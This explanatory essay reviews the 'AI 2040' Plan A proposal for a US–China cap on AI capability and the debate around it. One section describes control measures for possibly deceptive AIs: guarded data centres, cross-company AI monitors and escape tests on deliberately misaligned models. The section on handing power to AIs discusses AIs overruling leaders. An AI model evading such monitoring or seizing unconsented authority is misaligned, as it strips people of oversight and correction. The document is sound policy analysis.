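The second principle is total research transparency. Companies publish how they design and train their models, how they try to align them, and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations stay private. This is partly a defence against hidden loyalties, since a company could swing an election by giving a popular chatbot a political bias too subtle for users to notice. It also lets outside researchers spot dangerous methods and build on good ones.

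The companies don't publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the model's safeguards, and a secret project could use the weights as a head start. Most of the training data also stays in a database that only AI auditors can search in full. One reader questioned this choice, guessing that the weights would be more useful than the code and data for auditing today's models because more existing tools work on weights. One of the plan's writers had the opposite intuition, but admitted that the team had overstated how much of the training data outsiders could check. The writer added that the plan could also work with a weaker form of transparency.

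Spreading AI widely is meant to stop a few executives or officials from controlling all the most powerful systems. This spread follows mostly from the first two principles. If the leading companies can't race ahead and have to publish their methods, dozens of others around the world can catch up. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last. Instead, they are starting with their own, which keeps improving their AI while the public has little idea of what they have.

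The fourth principle deals with a danger that the other three create. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and AI would improve faster than if nobody had slowed down. The plan therefore puts new data centres where a rival could quickly seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each owner would destroy its own chips rather than let the other side have them. The team calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

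Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the plan gives too much weight to the risks from companies and too little to the risks from governments. He argues that the horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. The plan would put monitoring equipment in data centres and let governments shut down most of the compute used for training. Krier says this system is good at catching countries that break the agreement but does little to stop governments from abusing their new powers.

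The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that a president can already commandeer a company or block its exports. It adds that transparency would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. One reader pointed out that a president who uses those powers today uses up political capital and may lose in court. This difference is important because permanent inspections would make intervention routine. In the discussion, one of the plan's writers agreed that greater government involvement was a downside for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

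### Why not race, and why not stop

The team's case against racing is meant to hold no matter who wins. The team expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. It doesn't expect the winner to be far ahead or to slow down voluntarily for safety, so people would probably lose control of the AI. If the winner did align its AI, a tiny group or even one person would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Those systems would offer their owners various plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world. *AI 2040* suggests that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because each trusts himself more than his rivals or Xi Jinping.

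The team is more sympathetic to people who want to stop AI development, but it thinks a ban could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race might then resume during another crisis. A long ban also gives a secret project more time to succeed. The team estimates that a country training AI on a small stock of hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but this is reassuring only if the rest of the world has finished its own AI development by then.

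Better technology would also make a ban harder to enforce. Training a dangerous model may now take a data centre the size of a small city, but improved chips and algorithms could eventually bring it within reach of a university, and inspectors couldn't watch every university. Alexander also argues, though the main text doesn't, that the longer the world waits, the longer it has to survive nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other dangers without help from advanced AI. He thinks these considerations allow a delay of a decade or two, but not a century.

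Stopping now would also leave researchers with weaker AI systems to study. Krier criticized the plan on these grounds, arguing that a pause at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have left everyone knowing much less about AI safety. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says this is why AI keeps getting more capable under Plan A until it is about as powerful as people can control.

Krier would rather let society muddle through by trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. The team replies that Plan A allows ten years of muddling through, while a race allows a few months at most. That is a good answer if a race would be that short. Even so, a limit that two governments control would rule out some experiments that companies could run, and Krier is right to count that as a drawback.

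### Training under a ceiling

In the early 2030s, the United States and China start letting companies train stronger AI systems, up to a capability limit that rises at the same time in both countries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek are still private and compete to sell their products worldwide. Regulators ban the most dangerous kinds of research but don't require every company to use the same alignment method. A company that notices something worrying can stop to investigate without falling far behind, because its competitors can't go above the limit either.

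The limit stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform the top human experts in every field. 80,000 Hours describes these systems as like humans, but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. The team chose this level because such systems could do an enormous amount of useful research and people could probably still contain them. Going even slightly further wouldn't be safe. The team estimates that without restrictions, superintelligence would follow two months later.

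At first nobody knows whether the expert-level systems are trustworthy, so Plan A begins with precautions in case they are not. The systems run in heavily guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards check everyone who enters or leaves to see if they are carrying storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the researchers' AIs do and report anything suspicious to human supervisors. Developers also make sure people can read the AIs' reasoning. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gave this up to go faster, but under Plan A there is less reason to hurry.

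Security teams regularly attack these defences to find weaknesses. Researchers also deliberately train some misaligned AIs, under especially strict conditions, to see what they would try and whether they could escape. If one escapes, the plan is to offer it a trade before treating it as an enemy.

The most delicate step is getting honest alignment research from AIs that may be deceptive. Researchers examine the AIs' inner workings, improve the training data and redesign the training process until the AIs seem to be doing the work in good faith. They can't yet guarantee that the AIs will behave well in every situation. But if the AIs really are cooperating, companies can run vast numbers of them to develop systems that humans understand much better, ideally with mathematical proof that they are safe.

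Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion years of thinking per calendar year, though some of the work would have to wait for experiments. If the problem still isn't solved, the pause can continue indefinitely, unlike the slowdown in *AI 2027*.

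Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a complete shutdown, thinks humans and AIs working together would probably settle on the wrong answer. He suspects the right answer is that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. After years of preparation, people might be unwilling to accept that and turn back. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the research might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

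The team shares part of this worry. Its biggest concern about the plan is that a harmful AI design could get through every safeguard. Outside reviewers and rival companies would make an error easier to catch, but they might all accept the same persuasive argument, especially if AIs had helped to write it.

*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* points out that companies have less reason to make discoveries they must publish. The team wants that effect on research that makes AI more capable, because nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. But the same rule could discourage investment in alignment research, on which the whole plan depends. Governments could pay for that research, and in this scenario they would have plenty of money.

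Another critic, John Wittle, objects that the humans treat the AIs as hostile until the end and then expect loyalty. Wittle doubts that anyone can create cooperation by force. Mowshowitz thinks developers could adopt a more cooperative approach to alignment without changing the rest of the plan.

### Growth, work and the Citizen's Dividend

In the scenario, the economy of the 2030s grows far faster than any country's ever has, despite the slowdown. Expert-level AI takes over most office work and runs large numbers of robots. Governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by restricting robot production and running a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which the state decides how much companies may add in total and the companies buy permits for their share.

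The caps are partly meant to keep the peace. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, America's would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and China would have good reason to fear it. For similar reasons, the countries confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them can inspect. Confining it also makes it harder for someone to turn a new medical technology into a biological weapon.

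Income from the permits pays for the Citizen's Dividend, a yearly payment that replaces lost wages. Its value depends on the amount of compute, because most other goods are rapidly becoming cheaper. Published accounts of the scenario give these figures, with the dividend adjusted for falling prices:

| Period | Economic outcome in the scenario | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2032–33 | GDP grows by about 85 per cent | 80,000 Hours |
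| 2033 | The dividend starts at $25,000 per person | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million per person | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs | 80,000 Hours |
| The 2030s as a whole | World GDP grows about 200-fold | *AI 2040* |

Krier gives a lower figure for the 2035 dividend, about $1 million, and the team doesn't dispute it in its reply. The 200-fold increase averages about 70 per cent a year, which is below the cap.

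The dividend is harder to reconcile with the growth figures. It rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time. Paying $1.6 million to each of roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $540 trillion a year, or 17 times the current output of the United States. Even if the economy grew by 85 per cent in 2033 and doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach only about seven times its 2032 size. The adjustment for prices may explain part of the gap, since it is hard to say what a dollar is worth when machines can make most things for almost nothing.

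Kokotajlo expects people to be very comfortable in this world. Many would live in new homes built by robots, and they could buy far more than ten years earlier. He is less sure what will happen to society. He expects today's political factions to break up and new ideologies to appear, many based on ideas that AIs thought of first. Human thought would still limit the speed of social change, though people with AI advisers might change their minds faster than they do now.

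The scenario also depends on voters and politicians making good decisions throughout this upheaval. The AI Futures Project hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will show them what each policy would lead to. It is less confident in its proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which is meant to protect people from manipulation. When Krier called the tax absurd, it conceded that it didn't love the idea either and asked for better ones.

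### Would the economy change so quickly?

Many economists would reject these growth rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that a number of them doubted a developed economy could sustain growth above 10 per cent, because none ever has. Some thought shortages of energy and chips, and the time needed to build data centres, would limit growth. The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030, while the economy in *AI 2040* grows by much more than that in a single year.

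Krier doesn't expect growth to reach even 50 per cent in 2032. He argues that the team moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that can replace nearly all workers. The robots would have to be reliable and legal to use, and businesses would have to reorganise around them. Explosive growth would also require machines that build more machines with hardly any human help.

The AI Futures Project complained that Krier hadn't engaged with its detailed economic arguments. One of the plan's writers suggested that Krier didn't really believe in superintelligence. A reader replied that someone can expect extremely capable AI and still think it will spread slowly, or that customers will pay extra for things made by people. The writer thought such disagreements were usually really about how capable AI would become. The writer found it very hard to see how the effects could be small once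 huge numbers of AIs think better than people and hundreds of times faster.

That argument is strongest for research and office work, where thinking is most of the job. It is weaker for a hospital that can't use a new system until regulators approve it and an insurer agrees to cover it. A reader who installs AI systems for a living told Mowshowitz that liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge had proved stubborn obstacles. New companies built entirely around AI could avoid some of them, but new companies have usually taken decades to replace old ones.

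Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked part-time for the AI Futures Project as a consultant and critic, reached a similar conclusion from AI's record so far. Ngo thinks that someone who saw today's AI test scores 10 or 20 years ago would have predicted a transformed world, perhaps one in which AI had eliminated much of white-collar work or gained enormous political power. AI's actual effects on jobs and politics have been much smaller. Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI's power should therefore explain why the next decade won't bring another gap between AI's test scores and its effects on the world.

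Ngo isn't sure what causes the gap. AI may rely more on memory than people do, which would make it look better on tests that resemble its training. A few slow steps in adopting AI could also hold up everything else. His favourite explanation is that large numbers of clever agents don't automatically make progress together. His example is psychology, where many brilliant people have worked for decades without adding much to a reliable understanding of the mind. If he is right, a billion expert AIs might accomplish far less than the plan expects, in both alignment research and the economy.

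Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than in *AI 2027*, and that AI had added more to economic growth than he expected. He also thought that the use of AI to speed up AI research was having a real effect, probably the most important one. The revenue is good evidence that businesses will adopt useful software quickly, but much weaker evidence that robots could double the physical economy every year.

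Mowshowitz called slow adoption the strongest of Ngo's criticisms, but argued that it wouldn't change the central recommendations much. Governments could still inspect data centres and limit AI's capability if the economy were growing at 5 per cent. They would have far less money for the dividend, though they would presumably have fewer unemployed people to support.

Whether superintelligence is coming at all matters much more. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A, because the restrictions would impose a heavy burden for no benefit. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify considering a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extreme pandemic. Sceptics could accept because they don't expect these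 things to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

### Handing over power

In the scenario, alignment has become a science by 2038. People begin to trust the AIs in 2039 and hand over power to them in 2040. Before the handover, they have to decide what the AIs should value. An AI could obey its government, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on its own. Astral Codex Ten predicts that each country would either choose values for its AIs or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs would settle their differences by bargaining.

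The handover gives AIs only some powers of government, which Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions. The AIs would have the final say over nuclear weapons and anything else a leader could use to start a catastrophic war or destroy the agreement. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, for example, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to launch them.

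The reasoning is that once AI is fully aligned, people are the greatest remaining danger. A leader might break the agreement or start a war at any time, so delaying the handover prolongs the risk. After the handover, there is no need to hurry. The AIs in the story begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, in 2040, but Alexander says this is only to keep the narrative moving. He thinks that if they wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence would be safe, people should let them have it.

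The superintelligences then help human governments plan the long-term future, including how to divide up the galaxies. The team put this in an epilogue, partly because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

Ngo wants a much slower handover. He argues that two years after alignment becomes a science, experts might be confident that the AIs are safe, but most people couldn't understand the decision well enough to consent to it. He also thinks a coordinated handover would have to be run by international regulators, but the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there. And he doubts that anyone wants the scenario's "five centuries in five years" of progress. He suggests that even most people who want faster AI development don't expect it to go that fast.

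Ngo had advised the team to remove every date after the agreement. He feared that many people would learn only that the plan recommends giving power to AI by 2040. Mowshowitz defended the dates, arguing that critics would have dismissed a story without them as too vague. He also said that he and the team would prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario.

The plan allows the pause to continue, so governments could postpone the handover until the public was ready. But the team's reasons for not waiting too long would still apply. If the agreement looked shaky in 2040, leaders might feel they had to hand over power before most voters had agreed, which is when consent would matter most. Mowshowitz notes that people would have no leverage over the AIs after the handover, so they would keep their remaining powers only as long as the AIs respected those powers. A country that regretted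 the decision a year later might be unable to reverse it.

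## Would the Plan A agreement hold?

The rest of Plan A works only if the agreement between the United States and China lasts until people can safely hand over power to AI. Plan A's designers estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A constant risk of a little over 6 per cent a year would give the same result.

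The agreement could fail because one side secretly builds advanced AI, or because both sides can see what is happening but can't agree on how to respond. The AI Futures Project has studied cheating in much more detail than such disagreements, although its own estimates suggest cheating is the smaller danger.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Verification starts with each country declaring which AI chips it has and where they are. The governments then control the supply of new chips, move as many chips as they can into inspected data centres, known as whitesites, and monitor what those data centres run.

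New chips are the easiest to track. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre. Older chips are harder to track because their owners bought them before there was a register of chips. Gathering them into large sites gives inspectors fewer places to watch, and any big collection of chips elsewhere then needs an explanation.

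Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal whether it is running an existing model, which the initial pause allows, or training a new one, which the pause forbids. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to check this afterwards. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If an auditor later questioned any of the traffic, the owner would have to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would check that the data matched the hash and that the work had followed the rules, while keeping the contents private.

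Another method is recomputation, in which auditors repeat a random sample of the work to check whether it gives the declared result. Suppose they repeat one computation in 1,000. A company that makes 1,000 false declarations then has a 63 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one that makes 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. A small sample can therefore expose large-scale cheating, as long as the rules limit the size of each computation. Auditors would still need a reliable way to tell whether the work they repeated was training.

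The technology for verifying the agreement is not ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot of recomputation, which covers one rack of chips, and a test site run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says the technology would take one or two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, by David (in Somerville), concluded on 1 December 2026 that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A rival treaty proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, would similarly require chips to be monitored continuously on site or kept off until remote monitoring became secure.

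*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a later paper by two of Plan A's writers, examines a more modest system in which AI companies publish how they divide their compute between research and other work. In its example, a company that slows down cuts the share going to research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. The paper finds that the basic version of this disclosure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. It argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The result concerns chips that companies have already declared, which suggests that checking how companies use their chips will be harder than counting them.

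### How much could stay hidden

The percentages people cite look inconsistent. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* says that the scheme would track 98.5 per cent of chips. People also put the share of compute in large sites at about 99 per cent. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret Chinese programme could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute.

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. If inspectors can locate 98.5 per cent of chips, the other 1.5 per cent could include chips that nobody is hiding, such as those belonging to small firms with poor records. The diversion estimate counts only the chips one government could gather for a secret project. The 99 per cent figure describes the size of sites, and sites of any size can be declared or secret. Some differences may also come from revisions, since Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*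 (2026) found that the team was still correcting its supplements in late September.

The diversion estimate is an 80 per cent interval, so the team sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The team assumes that America carries out the policies competently, that China competently begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that America gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion, though American officials might strongly suspect it.

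In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. The estimated range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's writers put the hidden project in the story at about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. A reader was baffled that this project would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies could have done in about one year. The writer replied that compute drives progress, and that about half of the 200 million were doing AI research before the deal. The hidden project would have one two-hundredth as much compute.

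Chips also wear out. Another reader thought most would fail within about five years, and a secret project would struggle to replace them. The team's best guess is that such a project has around a 10 per cent chance of secretly building AI that outperforms the top human experts before 2040. A later agreement would make the project more dangerous, because the project could start with better AI. In the story, the agreement comes about a year before AI can fully automate coding.

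Plan A does give the hidden project one great advantage, access to everyone else's published research. In response, the team proposes making AI improve mainly through extra compute, which a secret project can't easily obtain, and holding back new algorithms, which it could copy. Regulators would also steer companies towards methods that are hard to copy, such as software designed for particular hardware. But this approach requires the legitimate data centres to keep growing, and they would be a danger if the agreement failed.

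### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of compute to dry tinder. In his analogy, a city has stopped a fire at its gates but is building huge flammable structures inside to help people study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

The arithmetic starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is a fivefold increase each year and roughly a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033. One more year at that rate, followed by six years of slower growth, brings about another hundredfold increase by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an explosion would have taken a year with the compute of 2030, the later figures are:

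| Date | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | One year |
| Start of 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If each tenfold increase in compute made the explosion only three times faster, an explosion in 2040 would be 81 times faster and take four and a half days, which is still too little time for a government to debate a response.

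A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use every published algorithm that governments had banned as too dangerous. Through the 2030s, more companies and countries would catch up with the leaders and become able to start a rapid explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to start one, and therefore a reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson points out that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone loses little if it happens 100 times faster. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and expects compute shortages to prevent a rapid explosion, should be much more worried, because a failed Plan A could create the disaster it was meant to prevent.

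### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's answer to the tinder problem is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's AI hardware but would lose its own as a result. The plan places American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and makes each country's chips depend on regular encrypted messages from the other. If China caught America breaking the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia.

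Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related idea, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, in 2025. When *AI 2040* appeared without mentioning it, Hendrycks objected in the comments, and the team apologised and promised a footnote.

One difficulty is that an intelligence explosion could be over before inspectors confirm a violation. If confirmation takes three days, it would use up about a fifth of a two-week explosion and come far too late for one that lasts 14 hours. By the time inspectors are sure, the country that broke the deal might also have copied its new AI elsewhere, which would give it a head start in rebuilding.

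Destroying data centres also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of America and others within reach of China. America could then no longer stop Europe without trusting China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

Davidson worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage other countries from punishing the one that broke the agreement. If America starts a secret intelligence explosion, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can leave them alone and join the race. Losing its data centres would be a certain and immediate loss, while the danger from AI would still be disputed.

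Chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with the data centres, because surviving factories could soon replace the lost hardware and surviving robots could rebuild the factories. By the late 2030s this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects vastly stronger resistance to this much greater loss.

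The threat is therefore credible only while both governments believe that a rapid intelligence explosion would probably end in disaster. If they do, even losing most of the economy is the better choice. But that belief may be hard to sustain after ten years in which expert-level AI has mostly behaved well and made everyone rich.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would fix the delay and the loss of nerve, but it would give AI this enormous power years before the planned handover. False alarms would also be disastrous. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰).

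### Seeing a violation, and profiting from one

The blogger 1a3orn points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Russia and the United States both have radar that can detect a missile launch, and each knows that the other has it. An AI violation would probably be harder to recognise, because the evidence would look more like a set of suspicious records that experts interpret differently. Nuclear deterrence would be much less stable if the warning of an attack depended on specialists who often disagreed.

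The agreement has to cover both obvious and ambiguous violations. Chips missing from a declared site, or an owner refusing to let inspectors in, might be almost as obvious as a launch. It would be much harder to decide whether a new training method counted as forbidden research.

A government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. 1a3orn imagines China deciding that it could manage without advanced chips better than America could, and destroying everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would do it on impulse.

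America would also have a motive to break the agreement. Davidson says it would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, where the other couldn't destroy them, in proportion to what it had before the deal. America would have 80 per cent of these chips and China 8 per cent. Destroying all the other chips would leave America with ten times as much compute as China, instead of less than twice as much. An American president who regretted letting China catch up might find that tempting, although both countries would be far poorer.

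### Limiting compute instead of software

Davidson proposes reversing the plan by halting the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting AI improve slowly through better software. Less computing power would accumulate, so the pause would be more stable and a failure less dangerous. If the world allowed only a tenfold increase in compute by 2040, then by his arithmetic an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about ten weeks, compared with 14 hours under Plan A.

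The drawback is that software improvements may make AI harder to understand. Developers with plenty of compute can run enormous models that reason in readable English, but those with less may need smaller models that reason in strings of numbers, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*. The vast numbers of AI researchers that Plan A relies on to solve alignment would also have less compute. Software ideas are also easier for a secret project to obtain.

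Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but favours starting with software because that makes it easier to change course later. If software becomes too hard to align, governments can build more data centres. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't verify the agreement, they would have to persuade people to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world. This is a strong argument if governments can keep the new software from spreading, but a leak to hidden projects couldn't be reversed either.

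Readers on Forethought's site also objected that software progress is hard to predict. If someone discovered a method that learns from much less data and needs little hardware, data-centre inspectors would have far less control. One reader suggested keeping Plan A but slowing chip production.

Software is a problem for Plan A because regulators must recognise dangerous algorithms and ban them. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* described how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use, but leaves out important details. Academics notice that the AI also seems cleverer. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are busy with complaints that European AI is biased against minorities and that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique.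 Later tests suggest that it may be making AI more deceptive. The regulator takes another month to alert the president, who must then convince other world leaders that America would go to war over a test score, even though none of them had acted on an earlier rise in a bias score.

The reader thought such rules would slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two, but trusted governments much more to control factories and chips. The sketch is a good test of the scenario because every actor in it behaves plausibly, yet a possibly dangerous technique still spreads for months. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, since transparency alone might not discourage companies enough.

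Larsen said a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce, and wanted someone to write it out as a full scenario. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, already prefers this version, called Plan A*, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases.

### Settling disputes

In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that learns on the job in 2031. The economic value could be huge, but safety checks depend on studying a model before its release, and this kind of model could acquire new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The general rule is that a practice gets banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout",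 consider it unsafe.

1a3orn thinks this leaves out half of the deal. Countries usually sign agreements so that disputes won't depend entirely on who is stronger, which is why the World Trade Organization has a formal dispute procedure. Plan A puts much of each country's economy at its main rival's mercy, but specifies no steps between verbal protest and destruction. 1a3orn asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

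The gap may be hard to fill. If only America and China vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. The scenario avoids this difficulty because its governments keep making decisions that it presents as wise, but the voting rule does not make such decisions likely.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice, but he would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. Even if countries muddled through case by case, he argued, public research and mutually assured compute destruction would be a significant improvement on the present race. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure could stop countries from signing, because their leaders would be accepting a definite new vulnerability to escape a danger that still seemed vague.

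Kokotajlo's comparison with the present is a reasonable way to judge whether the plan would be worth having, but 1a3orn's point is about whether anyone would agree to it. Suppose the procedure were as simple as requiring members to suspend any disputed technique for 90 days while a joint panel studied it. If the suspension continued when the panel couldn't agree, either power could block any advance in which its rival was ahead. If the suspension lapsed, the country that wanted the technique would only have to wait out the 90 days.

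Milder penalties seem easier to add. For example, a country could shut down one data centre for a week by withholding the messages that keep it running, which would be harmful but not catastrophic. Inspectors could also use such a penalty when the evidence was too weak to justify destroying anything.

### Why China might refuse

China has a reason to sign only if it expects to lose the race. 1a3orn put America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and wasn't sure whether it would grow or shrink. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies that an AI-driven economy would need. Even if a short lead in AI would let America dominate, Chinese leaders might not believe it in time. If they feel confident in China's rise, they are unlikely to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

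Kokotajlo accepted that the team's argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he thought America would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country that is behind usually has the most to gain from one. His reasoning applies if one side is clearly behind and knows it. If both governments expect to win, neither has that reason to sign, and the deal depends on their shared fear of losing control of AI.

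A reader of *AI 2040* raised the different objection that what is good for China may not be good for Xi and his inner circle. The agreement could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening the leaders who have to approve it. The scenario considers the separate interests of the American president, Congress and AI companies, but mostly treats China as a single actor. Someone replied that these leaders would be in even more danger if they lost the race, because a victorious America might remove or kill them, but acknowledged that China's government currently treats AI as just an important economic and military technology.

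The terms that attract China could deter America. Plan A raises China's share of the world's compute from 8 to 20 per cent and gives it access to American research. If the deal later collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is now. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He considers this risk less important than the reduction in AI takeover risk, but would like a version of the plan that better preserves the present balance between the two countries.

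### Who could read the conversations

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects many early critics' description of chip monitoring as a "global panopticon". The monitoring is meant to let America and China know where all the chips are, so that the deal is "trustless", meaning that neither side could break it even if it wanted to. Scott Alexander recalls a Washington insider who was exasperated by technology executives claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce regulations he thought were obvious.

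That is a fair defence of a chip register, which doesn't reveal anyone's private life. But 1a3orn objects to monitoring what the chips run. Under the standard version of the plan, equipment in data centres can read the traffic as plain text. The AI Futures Project expects people to use AI for nearly everything, including running businesses and planning election campaigns, so governments could in principle see almost all of it.

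The plan does include some privacy. Zero data retention is a promise by an AI company not to keep a customer's questions or the answers. By 1a3orn's account, the plan limits how much compute the world may use under each level of protection:

| Protection | Worldwide limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| A weaker, probabilistic form of zero data retention | 100 million |
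| No zero data retention | 100 billion |

If the world used all of this, only about one part in a million would have full protection, and about one part in a thousand would have the weaker kind. People also couldn't avoid monitoring by running an advanced model on their own computers, because the plan bans new advanced open-weight models.

1a3orn adds that the plan has no way to enforce its privacy rules. It has elaborate arrangements to stop countries from leaving the chip agreement, but nothing comparable to stop them from quietly keeping everyone's data. Another critic in the same discussion argues more generally that for any plan that protects the public from its rulers, there is a very similar plan without the protections, and the governments negotiating the deal would prefer that one.

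Kokotajlo argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives he knew of, apart from a complete shutdown. Plan A would leave more companies in more countries with advanced AI, and let the public see how they trained and regulated it, which should make abuse harder. He agreed that America and China could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of the other plans. He said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more compute under zero data retention. A reader warned that open-weight models would let terrorists engineer pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that they probably would eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

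Another reader doubted that ordinary users would lose much, since the American government can already demand conversations from AI companies and few people run models at home. Companies that couldn't compete by building more capable AI might compete on privacy. European governments would want to stop one another from reading their secrets, so they might set up audits that protected other customers too. 1a3orn replied that private AI protects even people who don't use it, as encryption does. If many people use it, a government can't treat using it as suspicious, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it.

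Technology could reduce the conflict between privacy and verification. With the hashing method described above, auditors would normally hold only codes and send a small amount of traffic for checking. That could keep a foreign auditor from reading the conversations, but it wouldn't stop a government from demanding them from a company under its own laws. Negotiators could write the privacy rules into the treaty and make breaking them a violation like any other. China and America would then each have to let the other's inspectors judge how it treats its own citizens' data.

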